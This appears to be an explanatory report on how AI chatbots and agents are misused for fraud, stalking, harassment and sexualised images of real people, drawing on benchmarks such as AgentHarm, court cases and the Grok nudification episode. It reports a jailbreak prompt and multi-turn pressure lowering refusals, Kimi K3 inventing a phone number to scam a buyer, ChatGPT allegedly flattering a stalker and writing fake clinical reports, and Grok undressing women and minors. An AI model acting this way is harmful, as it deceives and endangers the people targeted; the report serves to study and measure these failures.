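An agent can send a scam message as well as write it, so researchers have begun to test whether models refuse to act. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) is an early and influential set of such tests. It contains 110 openly malicious tasks, ten in each of 11 categories, including fraud and harassment. In one fraud task, the agent must find a forger and order a fake passport. The websites, email accounts and other tools are imitations, so nobody is harmed. The agent earns points for each part of the task it completes and none for refusing.

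In 2024, Mistral Large 2 refused 1% of the tasks, GPT-4o 49% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85%. A single general-purpose jailbreak prompt cut Claude's refusal rate to 17%. These results cover all 11 categories together. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the tasks.

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) compared single requests with conversations in which another model played a persistent user, using four versions each of 44 of the tasks. Scores out of 100 measure how much of the harmful task the agent completed.

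| Model | Single request | Multi-turn, best of up to ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 32.3 |

Qwen3-Next scored 79 on harmless versions of the tasks, so in the multi-turn test it completed almost as much of the harmful tasks as it was capable of. GPT-5.1 scored 78 on the harmless versions but completed less than half as much of the harmful tasks as Qwen3-Next. Gemini's increase is small enough that it could be due to chance.

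The comparison exaggerates what conversation adds, because the multi-turn column reports the best of up to ten tries and the other column reports a single try. In the 2024 study, taking the best of five attempts raised GPT-4o's score from 71 to 84 with the same override text and no conversation. Some of the doubling for Claude and DeepSeek therefore probably comes from the extra tries. Real offenders can also try repeatedly, so the higher figures may be more realistic.

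Talokar and colleagues also tested three of the models in six other languages (Chinese, French, Hindi, Telugu, Ukrainian and Urdu) and found no consistent loss of safety outside English. Gemini was easier to misuse in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English, but Qwen was harder to misuse in Hindi and Telugu. They did not test Indonesian or Swahili, which some scam networks use.

In tests of simple defences on Qwen3-Next, OpenAI's content filter lowered the harmful scores by about 10% on average, and a short safety instruction to the agent lowered them by 37%. The instruction also reduced performance on harmless tasks by about 6%, and a scammer who runs his own agent can leave it out.

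### Fraud on a real phone

*It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on real phones instead of imitation tools. The researchers gave agents plain instructions to misuse 27 commercial apps, and a person blocked the last harmful step, such as tapping "send". In the fraud tasks, agents posted contact details to lure victims, impersonated customer service or pursued investment and romance scams.

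Most agents rarely refused fraud tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 1.4% of them in its first response, ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro refused 2.8%, and GPT-5.4 refused 41.7%. All three refused harassment more often, probably because an insult is visible in the instruction. Three small open-weight models built to operate phones refused nothing.

Almost every agent also completed fraud tasks more often than any other category when the researchers checked its choices against recorded sequences of correct steps. Many of the tasks need only a message or a post, which agents handle well. In one case, GPT-5.4 wrote ticket-resale scams to place under posts about a concert, then used a target's profile and past posts to tailor a message.

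The study's overall refusal rates are harder to interpret because Sun and colleagues defined misuse by Chinese regulations. Their tasks include promoting views against marriage and showing off wealth, so a model that complies has not necessarily failed by other standards. The separate figures for fraud avoid most of this problem.

A first response can also understate how often a model refuses. Across all categories, GPT-5.4 refused 38% of tasks at the first step but 76% of the 50 tasks run on an actual phone, often after it had begun. Other models went ahead with tasks they could identify as harmful. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, one of the small phone models, labelled 69% of the instructions harmful when asked to judge them but refused none when told to act. Mishra and colleagues found the same gap between recognising phishing and refusing to help with it.

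### Protecting the victim without refusing

A low refusal rate does not always mean that the victim loses money. In Squire's test of the furniture scam, Claude Opus 5.5 refused or warned the buyer in only 7 of 120 conversations, and Qwen3.8 never did. But Opus agreed in 88 conversations to take no money until delivery, so only 25 of its buyers paid in advance, compared with 89 of Qwen's buyers. Squire therefore recommends scoring what happens to the other person's money.

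As sellers, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 usually took payment in advance from trusting buyers. But when a buyer refused to pay a stranger they had no way of finding again, both models agreed to payment on delivery in nearly every conversation. Kimi K3 instead invented a phone number in 16 of its 30 conversations with this wary buyer, and the buyer paid all 16 times.

Meta's Muse often stopped selling and warned the buyer about the scam. But Muse was also playing the buyer, and in some conversations the buyer treated the warning as an attempt to hijack its instructions. In one, the seller then resumed its pitch and the buyer paid. A human buyer would probably have taken the warning more seriously, so the test may underrate Muse. It may overrate other models, because a model that plays a suspicious buyer will also seem safer as a seller.

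## Harassment and stalking campaigns that used a chatbot

Developers have given inside accounts of dozens of scam networks, but most public information about chatbots and stalking comes from lawsuits and prosecutions, where each side chooses what to show the court. In the best documented cases, a chatbot wrote material for a harasser, encouraged him to continue, or helped to organise a campaign. One lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT both wrote material for a harasser and encouraged him.

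### Clinical reports about a former partner

In April 2026 a woman using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI in a California court. She alleges that her former partner used GPT-4o, then available in ChatGPT, to write false psychological reports about her and sent them to her friends, family, colleagues and clients. The reports looked clinical and portrayed her as psychologically defective, abusive and dangerous, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026).

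The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions* gives more of her account. The man, a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur, used GPT-4o heavily for months and came to believe he had discovered a cure for sleep apnoea. When nobody took the discovery seriously, ChatGPT allegedly told him that "powerful forces" were watching him, including by helicopter. In July 2025 Doe urged him to stop using the chatbot and see a professional. He allegedly went back to ChatGPT, which assured him that he had the highest level of mental health.

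According to the complaint, GPT-4o made this a different kind of harassment because the man could produce long, authoritative-looking documents much faster than he could have written them himself. This is plausible, since a client can easily ignore an angry message from someone's former boyfriend but may take a document that resembles a psychologist's assessment more seriously. The woman then has to rebut it point by point.

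It is less clear how often a model should refuse such requests. Many people, including some who are trying to leave an abusive relationship, describe a partner's behaviour to a chatbot and ask what might explain it. There are fewer honest reasons to request a formal assessment of a named person whom no clinician has examined. But a user who sincerely believes that his former partner is dangerous will not sound like someone planning to harass her. This man may have thought his purpose was innocent, unlike scammers who knowingly disguise a criminal request as a harmless one.

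Doe wants the court to stop ChatGPT from generating and spreading diagnostic-style analyses of identifiable people. A ban would cover the reports she describes, but it would also affect people with honest questions about someone they live with, unless the court drew it narrowly. Her complaint also alleges that the chatbot encouraged the man to send her overt death threats. If the chat records confirm this, the failure would be much harder to excuse.

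### The account OpenAI suspended and restored

The lawsuit also alleges that in August 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated it. The next day, according to the complaint, a member of the safety staff reviewed the account, decided the suspension was a mistake and restored it. The man's chats allegedly named people he was targeting, and one was titled "Violence list expansion".

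The flag was for weapons that could kill many people, not for harassing one woman, so a reviewer could have checked only whether the man was planning a mass killing and cleared him without considering whether he was stalking anyone. What the reviewer looked at is not publicly known.

After regaining his account, the man repeatedly wrote to OpenAI's safety staff asking for urgent help, describing his situation as life-threatening and copying in Doe. He claimed to be writing 215 scientific papers at once, so quickly that he could not read them himself. In November, Doe filed her own abuse report. She says OpenAI called it "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict the account or contact her again.

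Police arrested the man in January 2026. Prosecutors charged him with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon, and he also faced a separate warrant for misdemeanour electronic harassment and stalking, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog. A court found him unfit to stand trial and sent him to a psychiatric facility, but Doe's lawyers said a procedural error by the state led to his release.

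OpenAI said it suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation. Doe sued the next day. OpenAI's statement is consistent with her account if "the situation" meant the man's release, but if it meant the harassment, the statement conflicts with the reply she says she received in November. OpenAI also said it was reviewing the lawsuit and had improved ChatGPT's training to recognise emotional distress, calm conversations and direct people to offline help.

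Doe asked for an emergency order requiring OpenAI to block the man's account, preserve his chats, prevent him from opening new accounts and tell her if he tried to return. OpenAI agreed to the block but not to the other demands, and argued in court that an injunction might affect the man's right to free speech. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs by 17 April, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports. It is unclear what the court decided in May or where the case stands now.

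The April order did not decide whether Doe's allegations are true. The logs could settle much of that by showing how the man asked for the reports, whether GPT-4o ever refused, and what it wrote about threats. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so ordinary users can no longer try similar requests on it there.

In a Florida case the following month, OpenAI alerted the FBI to messages in which Darren Zhou, 25, described plans to kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend, according to *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026). Over about two months, he had allegedly told ChatGPT which weapons he had bought and how he was tracking her movements. Detectives matched details in the chats to anonymous messages she had saved.

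Zhou pleaded guilty in August to aggravated stalking, written threats and a communications offence. The judge withheld a formal finding of guilt and gave him eight years' probation, two of them with a GPS ankle monitor. OpenAI may have become more willing to contact the police after Doe sued, or Zhou's messages may have been more explicit, but two cases are too few to tell. The chats were valuable evidence, whether or not ChatGPT helped write any of the messages she received.

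### Chatbots that posed as a victim

Doe's former partner allegedly used a chatbot to write about her. James Florence Jr., of Plymouth, Massachusetts, used chatbots to impersonate a victim. The Justice Department said he programmed several to hold text or voice conversations with strangers on social media.

Florence began using chatbots late in a campaign that ran from 2008 to 2024. He targeted more than a dozen women he knew, two of whom were minors when he began. He broke into their personal accounts and used more than 60 accounts on nearly 30 platforms to impersonate and abuse them. He also posted their personal information with thousands of fake sexual images and urged others to contact and shame them, according to the Justice Department. He did not need a chatbot to do serious harm, since the public had no access to a fluent one for most of those years.

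Automated impersonation can still make such a campaign worse by involving people who don't know they are taking part. A stranger who thinks he has been chatting with a woman may contact her or look for her in person, and the chatbot can continue the conversation while the harasser is asleep. Refusal training offers little protection against this, because instructions to play a woman with a certain name and job usually don't show whether she is real. A similar problem arose with Claude on the Chinese dating apps, although most of the people it played there were fictional.

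In the Justice Department's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), Florence admitted the allegations behind seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child pornography. In July 2025, a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison.

### A stalker's "therapist" and "best friend"

Brett Dadig, a 31-year-old from a borough near Pittsburgh, considered himself a social media influencer and made a podcast about his search for a wife. A federal grand jury indicted him in December 2025 on 14 counts of cyberstalking, interstate stalking and threats. The charges involved 11 women in Pennsylvania, Ohio, Florida, Iowa and New York, according to the Justice Department's *Whitehall Borough Resident Charged with Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking and Threats* (2025). Dadig met many of his victims at gyms, and when gyms in one city banned him, he moved on to another city. He turned up uninvited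 at women's homes and workplaces, tried to get them fired, published their names and locations, and talked about breaking their jaws and fingers.

In *Affidavit in Support of a Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Nestoryak (2025) describes a woman who met Dadig at an event in June 2025. He told her he had met his future wife, took her parents' numbers from her phone and texted them a photograph, saying he looked forward to being their son-in-law. The following Monday he appeared at the Pilates studio where she worked.

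She broke off contact within weeks. Dadig threatened to post about her if she did not answer, then published her full name and workplace on Instagram. In August she obtained a court order to keep him away, and he attacked her in a podcast episode about the order. Police arrested him twice that month for violating it. She lost sleep and moved out of her home.

Dadig said on his podcast that ChatGPT was his "therapist" and "best friend". He claimed it encouraged him to continue because the podcast was creating "haters", which meant he could make money from it. Ward's *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior* also quotes his claim that ChatGPT told him God planned for him to build a "platform". Court Watch's *ChatGPT told a violent stalker to embrace the haters, indictment says* quotes another reply, in which ChatGPT allegedly described people organising around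 his name, for good or ill, as "the definition of relevance". When he asked about his future wife, ChatGPT said she would be fit and he might meet her at a boutique gym.

According to the indictment, Dadig took these answers as encouragement to continue harassing women. But the quotations come from his podcast, not from chat records, and they don't include the questions he asked. He also had reason to repeat praise and leave out any advice to stop. If he told ChatGPT only that his podcast attracted angry comments, its answer was poor advice, but he had given it no sign that he was stalking anyone. The suggestion about gyms would be ordinary advice for almost any other user.

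In the exchanges quoted, Dadig asked about his career and his love life, and does not appear to have made a harmful request that the model could refuse. A test that counts refusals would miss this kind of failure, in which the model agrees too readily with someone whose account of events is badly distorted. The Decoder cites a study in *Science* which found that language models endorsed users' behaviour 49% more often than people did, even when that behaviour was harmful or illegal. The study also found that a single approving answer reduced people's willingness to resolve a conflict by up to 28%.

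Those results make it plausible that ChatGPT reinforced Dadig's view of himself as a man under attack. They don't show that it caused him to stalk anyone, which is a much more extreme outcome than being slower to make up after a quarrel. According to TribLive, his lawyer said he was severely mentally ill at the time and had been admitted to Florida hospitals three times that autumn. Illness could have contributed both to the stalking and to how he interpreted the chatbot's answers.

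The FBI statement from November 2025 sets out grounds for three cyberstalking charges without mentioning ChatGPT, so the charges evidently did not depend on the chatbot. The chatbot may still have been important, because the statement leaves out some of what the agent knew. FindLaw notes that prosecutors did not accuse OpenAI of wrongdoing.

Dadig pleaded guilty to 11 counts in March 2026. The Justice Department's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026) repeats that the indictment described his reliance on a chatbot's advice "while he was stalking his victims". His plea establishes that he stalked the women, but not what ChatGPT told him. In October a judge sentenced him to nearly four years in prison and called his behaviour "profound, outrageous, and inexcusable", according to WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing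 women online* (2026).

### A smear campaign that went ahead after a refusal

In mid-October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. She had publicly criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. OpenAI's February 2026 report lists six parts of the proposed plan, including spreading hostile comments, accusing Takaichi of far-right views, and sending politicians complaints from fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents.

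ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped. But at the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered five of the plan's six parts, leaving out only a proposal to spread favourable comments about Inner Mongolia, so the operation had apparently carried out most of the plan without ChatGPT.

OpenAI's investigators found one of the campaign's hashtags on several platforms from late October. The posts reached almost nobody. By late November, no video they found had more than four views, and the most popular cartoon on one art-sharing site had 108 views. According to the user, platforms removed nearly 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

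This poor result can't be credited to the refusal, because there is no version planned with ChatGPT's help to compare it with. Another case in the same report suggests that better text might not have made much difference. A user linked to a Russian network generated seven posts with a single request, and investigators found six of them on different X accounts. One post, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57.

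Although ChatGPT refused to help plan the Takaichi campaign, it edited the user's regular reports on what Chinese officials called "cyber special operations", a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. In one report, the user claimed that 300 people worked on it in a single province. The user also mentioned more than 100 tactics.

Some of these tactics amounted to state-backed bullying. Operators claimed to have spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for a living dissident, Jie Lijian. They said they had provoked another, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. The user also described a website with personal information on more than 20 dissidents, and hostile posters that plain-clothes officers put up near the homes of one critic's relatives.

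OpenAI could not verify all of this, but some of it matches public evidence. False reports of Jie's death spread online in August 2023, and X had restricted Hui's account by the end of November 2025. The user also claimed in the reports that some dissidents had become less active or given up.

Audience figures are a poor measure of that kind of harm, because a threatening message sent directly to a dissident, or a poster outside his parents' home, can do harm even if only one person reads it. One update recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 received over 300 shares or comments, a very weak result for propaganda.

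In the Takaichi case, ChatGPT refused to give advice, as intended, but this did not stop the campaign. The operation still had staff, fake accounts and other models. The user's reports mentioned experiments with two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. A refusal might do more to hinder a lone harasser, who has no colleagues to finish the plan.

ChatGPT refused to plan the smear campaign but edited the user's reports. OpenAI does not explain the difference, but it may have arisen because planning calls for new ideas on how to hurt someone, while editing mostly improves the description of things that have already happened. Editing is not harmless, though, because clear reports help an organisation decide which tactics to repeat and whom to target next. A test that included only the planning request would have recorded a refusal rate of 100% for this user.

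However, OpenAI learned about the wider operation largely because the user kept asking ChatGPT to edit reports on it. If ChatGPT had refused those requests too, the user would probably have switched to another model, and OpenAI would have known much less when it banned the account. Investigators can examine a request whether or not the model fulfils it, so this is only a weak reason to help harassers edit their reports. Still, how a company follows up on a suspicious request can matter more than how the model answers it.

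### Bullying among pupils

None of these cases involves a pupil using chatbot-written text against a classmate. They became public because a victim sued, prosecutors brought charges or OpenAI published an investigation, and bullying at school seldom leads to any of those. A teacher who finds out who sent a cruel message has little reason to ask whether a chatbot wrote it, and the message rarely shows it. Pupils could therefore be doing this often and leaving almost no public record.

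The adult cases also may not show what pupils would gain from a chatbot. Most teenagers can write an insult without help. A chatbot could help a bully more by rewriting the same taunt in the styles of a dozen invented classmates, so that it seems to come from a group. Scammers already do something similar when they fill a WhatsApp group with invented investors.

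## Sexualised images of real people made on request

Image software lets teenagers make convincing fake nudes of classmates, which few could make by hand. A pupil needs only a photograph from the victim's social media account, and the result can shame her even among people who know it is fake. A politician quoted in *AI Act*, a European Parliament press release on banning such tools, said their purpose was "humiliating, degrading and objectifying" real people, overwhelmingly women.

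The American child-protection charity Thorn surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). About one in eight knew someone who had been targeted with such images, and one in 17 said they had been targeted themselves. If the respondents were a random sample, the true share who had been targeted would lie between roughly 5% and 7%. Only 2%, about two dozen people, admitted making an image, which is probably an undercount. Thorn did the survey in 2024, more than a year before the best-known case involving a chatbot, so it is weak evidence of how many young people use chatbots rather than other apps to make these images.

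### An app with one purpose and a chatbot with many

Someone using a dedicated "nudification" app has to find it, upload a photograph and then send the result to other people. At the time, xAI developed the chatbot Grok and owned the social network X, where Grok had a public account. Anyone could reply to a woman's post and ask Grok to alter her picture. Grok would publish the new version in the same thread, where she and her followers could see it, so the user did not have to share it separately.

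Responsibility is also easier to assign for a dedicated app, whose maker plainly intends the harm, than for a general chatbot, whose maker can blame the users. On 3 January 2026 Elon Musk, who controlled X and xAI, said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. xAI's terms also made users responsible for what they generated.

AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European research group, rejects this defence. It argues that the misuse was foreseeable because plain requests worked, without users having to get round any safeguard. That seems right, at least once thousands of the images were appearing in public. The purpose is also clear from the request itself when someone asks a chatbot to undress a stranger, unlike when a scammer asks for a translation.

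### What people asked Grok to do

In August 2025 xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's website. Requests to undress people in photographs on X increased over the following months and multiplied after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. The New York Times reported that Grok posted 311,762 images of all kinds in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*).

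*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), which AI Forensics published on 5 January, gives the most detailed account of the requests. Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok's account between 25 December and 1 January, without filtering by subject. At least a quarter asked for an image. About 95% of the posts were replies, and 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than the original post's author. The reply figures include people who only asked Grok a question, so they don't measure how often someone altered another person's photograph.

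Bouchaud also collected 20,000 images that Grok made for about 8,500 users in the same week. A Google model classified 53% of them as showing people in underwear, swimwear or similarly little clothing. Women made up 81% of those. Only 6% of all the images showed a recognisable public figure, so most of the people depicted were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

About 2% of the images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. Bouchaud examined these by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal clothing, some of them very young. In most of the other examples, a teenager had posted her own picture with a harmless request, and other users then asked for altered versions. Under one of these posts, some requests mocked the girl's body and others sexualised her, and Grok fulfilled every one that Bouchaud documented. This resembles ordinary cyberbullying, in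 which several people attack one target in front of an audience.

### Four estimates of the volume

The New York Times used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of the images and another to judge whether the image was sexual. Its reporters checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 and extrapolated to a total of 4.6 million. Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, analysed what Grok's account posted over 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

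| Estimate | Images examined | Period | Finding | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | 53% in minimal clothing | None |
| Oh | One day's posts | Early January | About 6,700 an hour suggestive or "nudifying" | None |
| New York Times | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | At least 41% sexualised images of women | 1.8 million in nine days |
| CCDH | 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | 65% sexualised images of anyone | 3.0 million in 11 days |

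The gap between the New York Times and CCDH estimates has much more to do with definitions than with sampling error. The New York Times counted only women and used a conservative threshold. CCDH included men and children, and counted anyone in revealing clothing such as swimwear. Sampling error explains almost none of the gap. CCDH counted 12,995 sexualised images in its sample, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and a random sample of that size has a margin of error under one percentage point. CCDH's automated classifier had an F1 score of 95%, according to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026). That score combines the share of flagged images that were flagged correctly with the share of all images in the category that the classifier found.

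The New York Times's total works out to about 8,300 images an hour and CCDH's to about 11,400. Oh's figure of 6,700 is lower but of the same order, so the four analyses agree that Grok was producing sexualised images in very large numbers. They cannot show how many people were harmed, because one woman could appear in dozens of images, and a classifier given only the finished image cannot determine whether she is a real person or whether she consented.

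The number of images showing children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of apparent children in its sample and estimated a total of about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, which doesn't account for mistakes about age. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes the total as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. But 23,000 is the central estimate, not the minimum, and CCDH's definition of a sexualised image is probably wider than the legal definition of abuse material in some countries.

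### The restrictions and what people found afterwards

X first limited Grok's image features to paying users on 8 January, according to the New York Times, or 9 January, according to AI Forensics. The number of images fell sharply, but paying users could still make the same requests. AI Forensics reported that verified users accounted for 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards.

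About a week later, on 14 or 15 January, X announced that nobody could use Grok's account to make images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, the restriction applied worldwide to altering photographs in this way, but applied to generating such images from scratch only where they are illegal.

AI Forensics had rechecked the account on 13 and 14 January and found that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10%. The group inferred that X had installed some safeguards. If so, X probably did this before the announcement, which came no earlier than the recheck. Paying users may also have been asking for different things. The figure doesn't measure how often Grok complied with requests, because it is a share of the images Grok posted and a refused request produces no image.

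After the second restriction, Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Neither restriction applied to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. AI Forensics found that the private images were far more explicit than those on X, and that Grok could still produce sexualised images of individuals on 20 January.

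On 15 January, 29% of the Grok-generated sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still available on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

Reuters reported that Grok still sexualised people in photographs even when the user said those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that Grok was still hosting sexualised fakes of famous women months after xAI's promise. It also reports that Google's Gemini rejected one request but fulfilled another for a demeaning image of a celebrity. The weakness is therefore not unique to Grok, though two requests are too few to show how common it is elsewhere.

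### Investigations without a verdict

Regulators reacted within days, but the two most closely watched investigations remain undecided almost a year later. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened its inquiry under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open on 14 October, when the regulator began deciding whether X had broken its duties. Ofcom also disclosed new restrictions on Grok that day, and narrowed the rest of the inquiry to illegal content and complaint handling. Before finding against X, it must issue a provisional decision and let the company respond.

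The European Commission ordered X on 8 January to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. Its investigation falls under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025. The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December 2026.

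Even a decision against X might not affect Grok's own website and app, which the Digital Services Act did not cover as of January, according to AI Forensics. British law has a similar gap for some chatbots. According to the law firm Katten, the Online Safety Act does not apply to a chatbot that interacts only with its user, does not search multiple websites and cannot generate pornography. Grok could generate pornography, so the exemption would not cover it.

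French prosecutors and California's attorney general also opened investigations in January. Malaysia and Indonesia went further and blocked Grok altogether on 12 January.

### What the EU ban covers

An EU ban on AI nudification began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban to the AI Act, prohibits two kinds of system. The first, which includes nudification apps, is intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. The second, which could include general chatbots, has a different purpose but lacks reasonable safeguards, so users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without significant technical modification.

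The regulation lists measures that could count as safeguards, including refusal training, filters on requests and outputs, and abuse detection. A provider must also correct misuse that it observes or others report. This places much more of the responsibility on the developer than xAI's terms did.

However, the ban covers images of adults only if they show sexually explicit activity or intimate parts, such as genitals or exposed breasts or buttocks. It expressly excludes partly nude images that show neither. Many of the bikini images that caused the outcry would therefore fall outside the ban, even though it was nicknamed the "Grok amendment". Other laws may still apply to them, and a separate part of the ban covers images of children.

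The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A nudification app with annual sales of €1 million would face a fine of at most €70,000. National authorities can also remove the app from the market (Euronews, 2026), which may be a greater threat to a small operator than the fine.

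Some countries are not ready to enforce the ban. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Belgium still had to pass a law and had set no date for the vote.

The ban will probably have little direct effect on pupils who make the images. It applies to "deployers" who use a system for this purpose, but the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. Criminal law or school discipline would normally apply to a pupil who uses AI to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph.

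### Why an image is easier to screen than a message

The violation in a fake nude is visible in the picture, whereas a cruel message can look harmless to anyone except the person who receives it. A content filter can compare the original photograph with the altered one and detect that the person is wearing less, without any information about who she is or what the user plans to do. Since the filter can check the finished image, an innocent explanation in the request need not affect the result.

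A developer cannot tell from a picture whether the person in it consented, but can avoid that question by refusing to undress any identifiable person. This would inconvenience some honest users, such as people trying on swimwear virtually, but far less than refusing to translate affectionate messages because some come from scammers. Unlike most chatbot developers, X could also check whether the user requesting the change had posted the photograph.

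A nudity filter would still miss other humiliating pictures. AI Forensics gives the example of an image that removes a Muslim woman's hijab. A stranger might see only a woman with uncovered hair, because the harm, as with a cruel message, depends on who she is and who sees it.

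## How often models refuse to harass, and what refusing too much costs

Abusive text is harder to screen than altered photographs because the same cruel sentence may be an attack, a line from a novel or a victim quoting a message she received. This ambiguity also makes it hard to test how well models refuse to harass people.

### A simulated harasser and victim

*Echoes of Human Malice in Agents* (Padhi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which one AI agent plays a harasser and another plays the victim. A separate model turned real abusive posts from Twitter and Instagram into scenarios and then into sample conversations. Each scenario had a platform, two account names and a goal for the harasser. In the test, the harasser received its role and goal, and the two agents talked for up to ten turns.

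An automated grader checked the first five turns for refusals and eight kinds of abuse. The researchers define an insult as abusive or degrading language meant to offend the recipient, and "flaming" as a short, heated argument in rude or vulgar language. One message can count as both.

They tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table shows, for the simplest version of the test, the share of conversations in which each kind of abuse appeared at least once.

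| Kind of abuse | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 63.8% | 39.4% |
| Insults | 50.6% | 26.6% |
| Flaming | 38.8% | 15.7% |
| Attacks on intelligence | 14.6% | 11.8% |
| Race, culture or sexuality | 8.8% | 5.5% |
| Curses or exclusion | 7.3% | 20.0% |
| Threats or blackmail | 3.6% | 12.2% |
| Sexual harassment | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flooding with repeated messages | 0.2% | 0% |

Across four versions of the test with the untuned Llama, insults appeared in 44% to 51% of conversations and flaming in 31% to 39%. Tampering with the models raised most rates sharply. Abuse about race, culture or sexuality reached 41% of Llama's conversations, but sexual harassment stayed below 5%.

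Llama's figures probably overstate how much abuse the untuned model wrote. Each conversation opened with a message from the researchers' own dataset, and the grader may have scored that message. In the first scored turn, insults appeared in about 41% of conversations in all four versions, and the rates for other kinds of abuse were almost identical too. The versions gave the model different instructions, which should have changed the wording at least a little if the model had written that turn. By the fifth turn, the insult rate was 13% or lower. Padhi and colleagues interpret this drop as the model's safety training taking effect again, but if the grader scored the prepared opening, the model's own insult rate may not have fallen.

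In that case, untuned Llama produced its own insult in between 13% and 29% of conversations in the simplest version. The lower figure is the rate for the fifth turn alone, and the higher is the sum of the rates for turns two to five. Gemini's first-turn rate in the same version was only 8%, so its total may be closer to the true rate. The two columns are therefore a poor basis for ranking the models.

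The researchers conclude that guardrails are weaker against ordinary insults than against sexual or racial abuse, perhaps because developers have concentrated on the content most likely to bring lawsuits and bad publicity. The evidence is stronger for racial abuse than for sexual abuse. At each turn after the first, abuse about race, culture or sexuality appeared in fewer than 1% of untuned Llama's conversations, while insults appeared in up to 13%. Sexual harassment stayed rare even in models that had almost stopped refusing, which suggests that the scenarios seldom prompted it.

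Llama refused in about 11% of turns and Gemini in about 25%. These figures are not comparable with the refusal rates in the fraud tests, because they count turns instead of requests. The grader also counted a turn as a refusal only if the model explicitly apologized or said it could not help, so a model playing the harasser that turned polite would count as neither abusive nor refusing.

Both models are poor guides to how current ones behave. Llama 3.1 8B was small even when it was new, and Google has since replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash. The task also differs from most chatbot-assisted bullying because the model had to conduct the harassment itself. A pupil who wants one taunt for a class chat asks for much less, and the request contains fewer signs of harassment. In the phone tests by Sun and colleagues, newer models refused harassment more often than fraud, although those tasks were also instructions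 to an agent.

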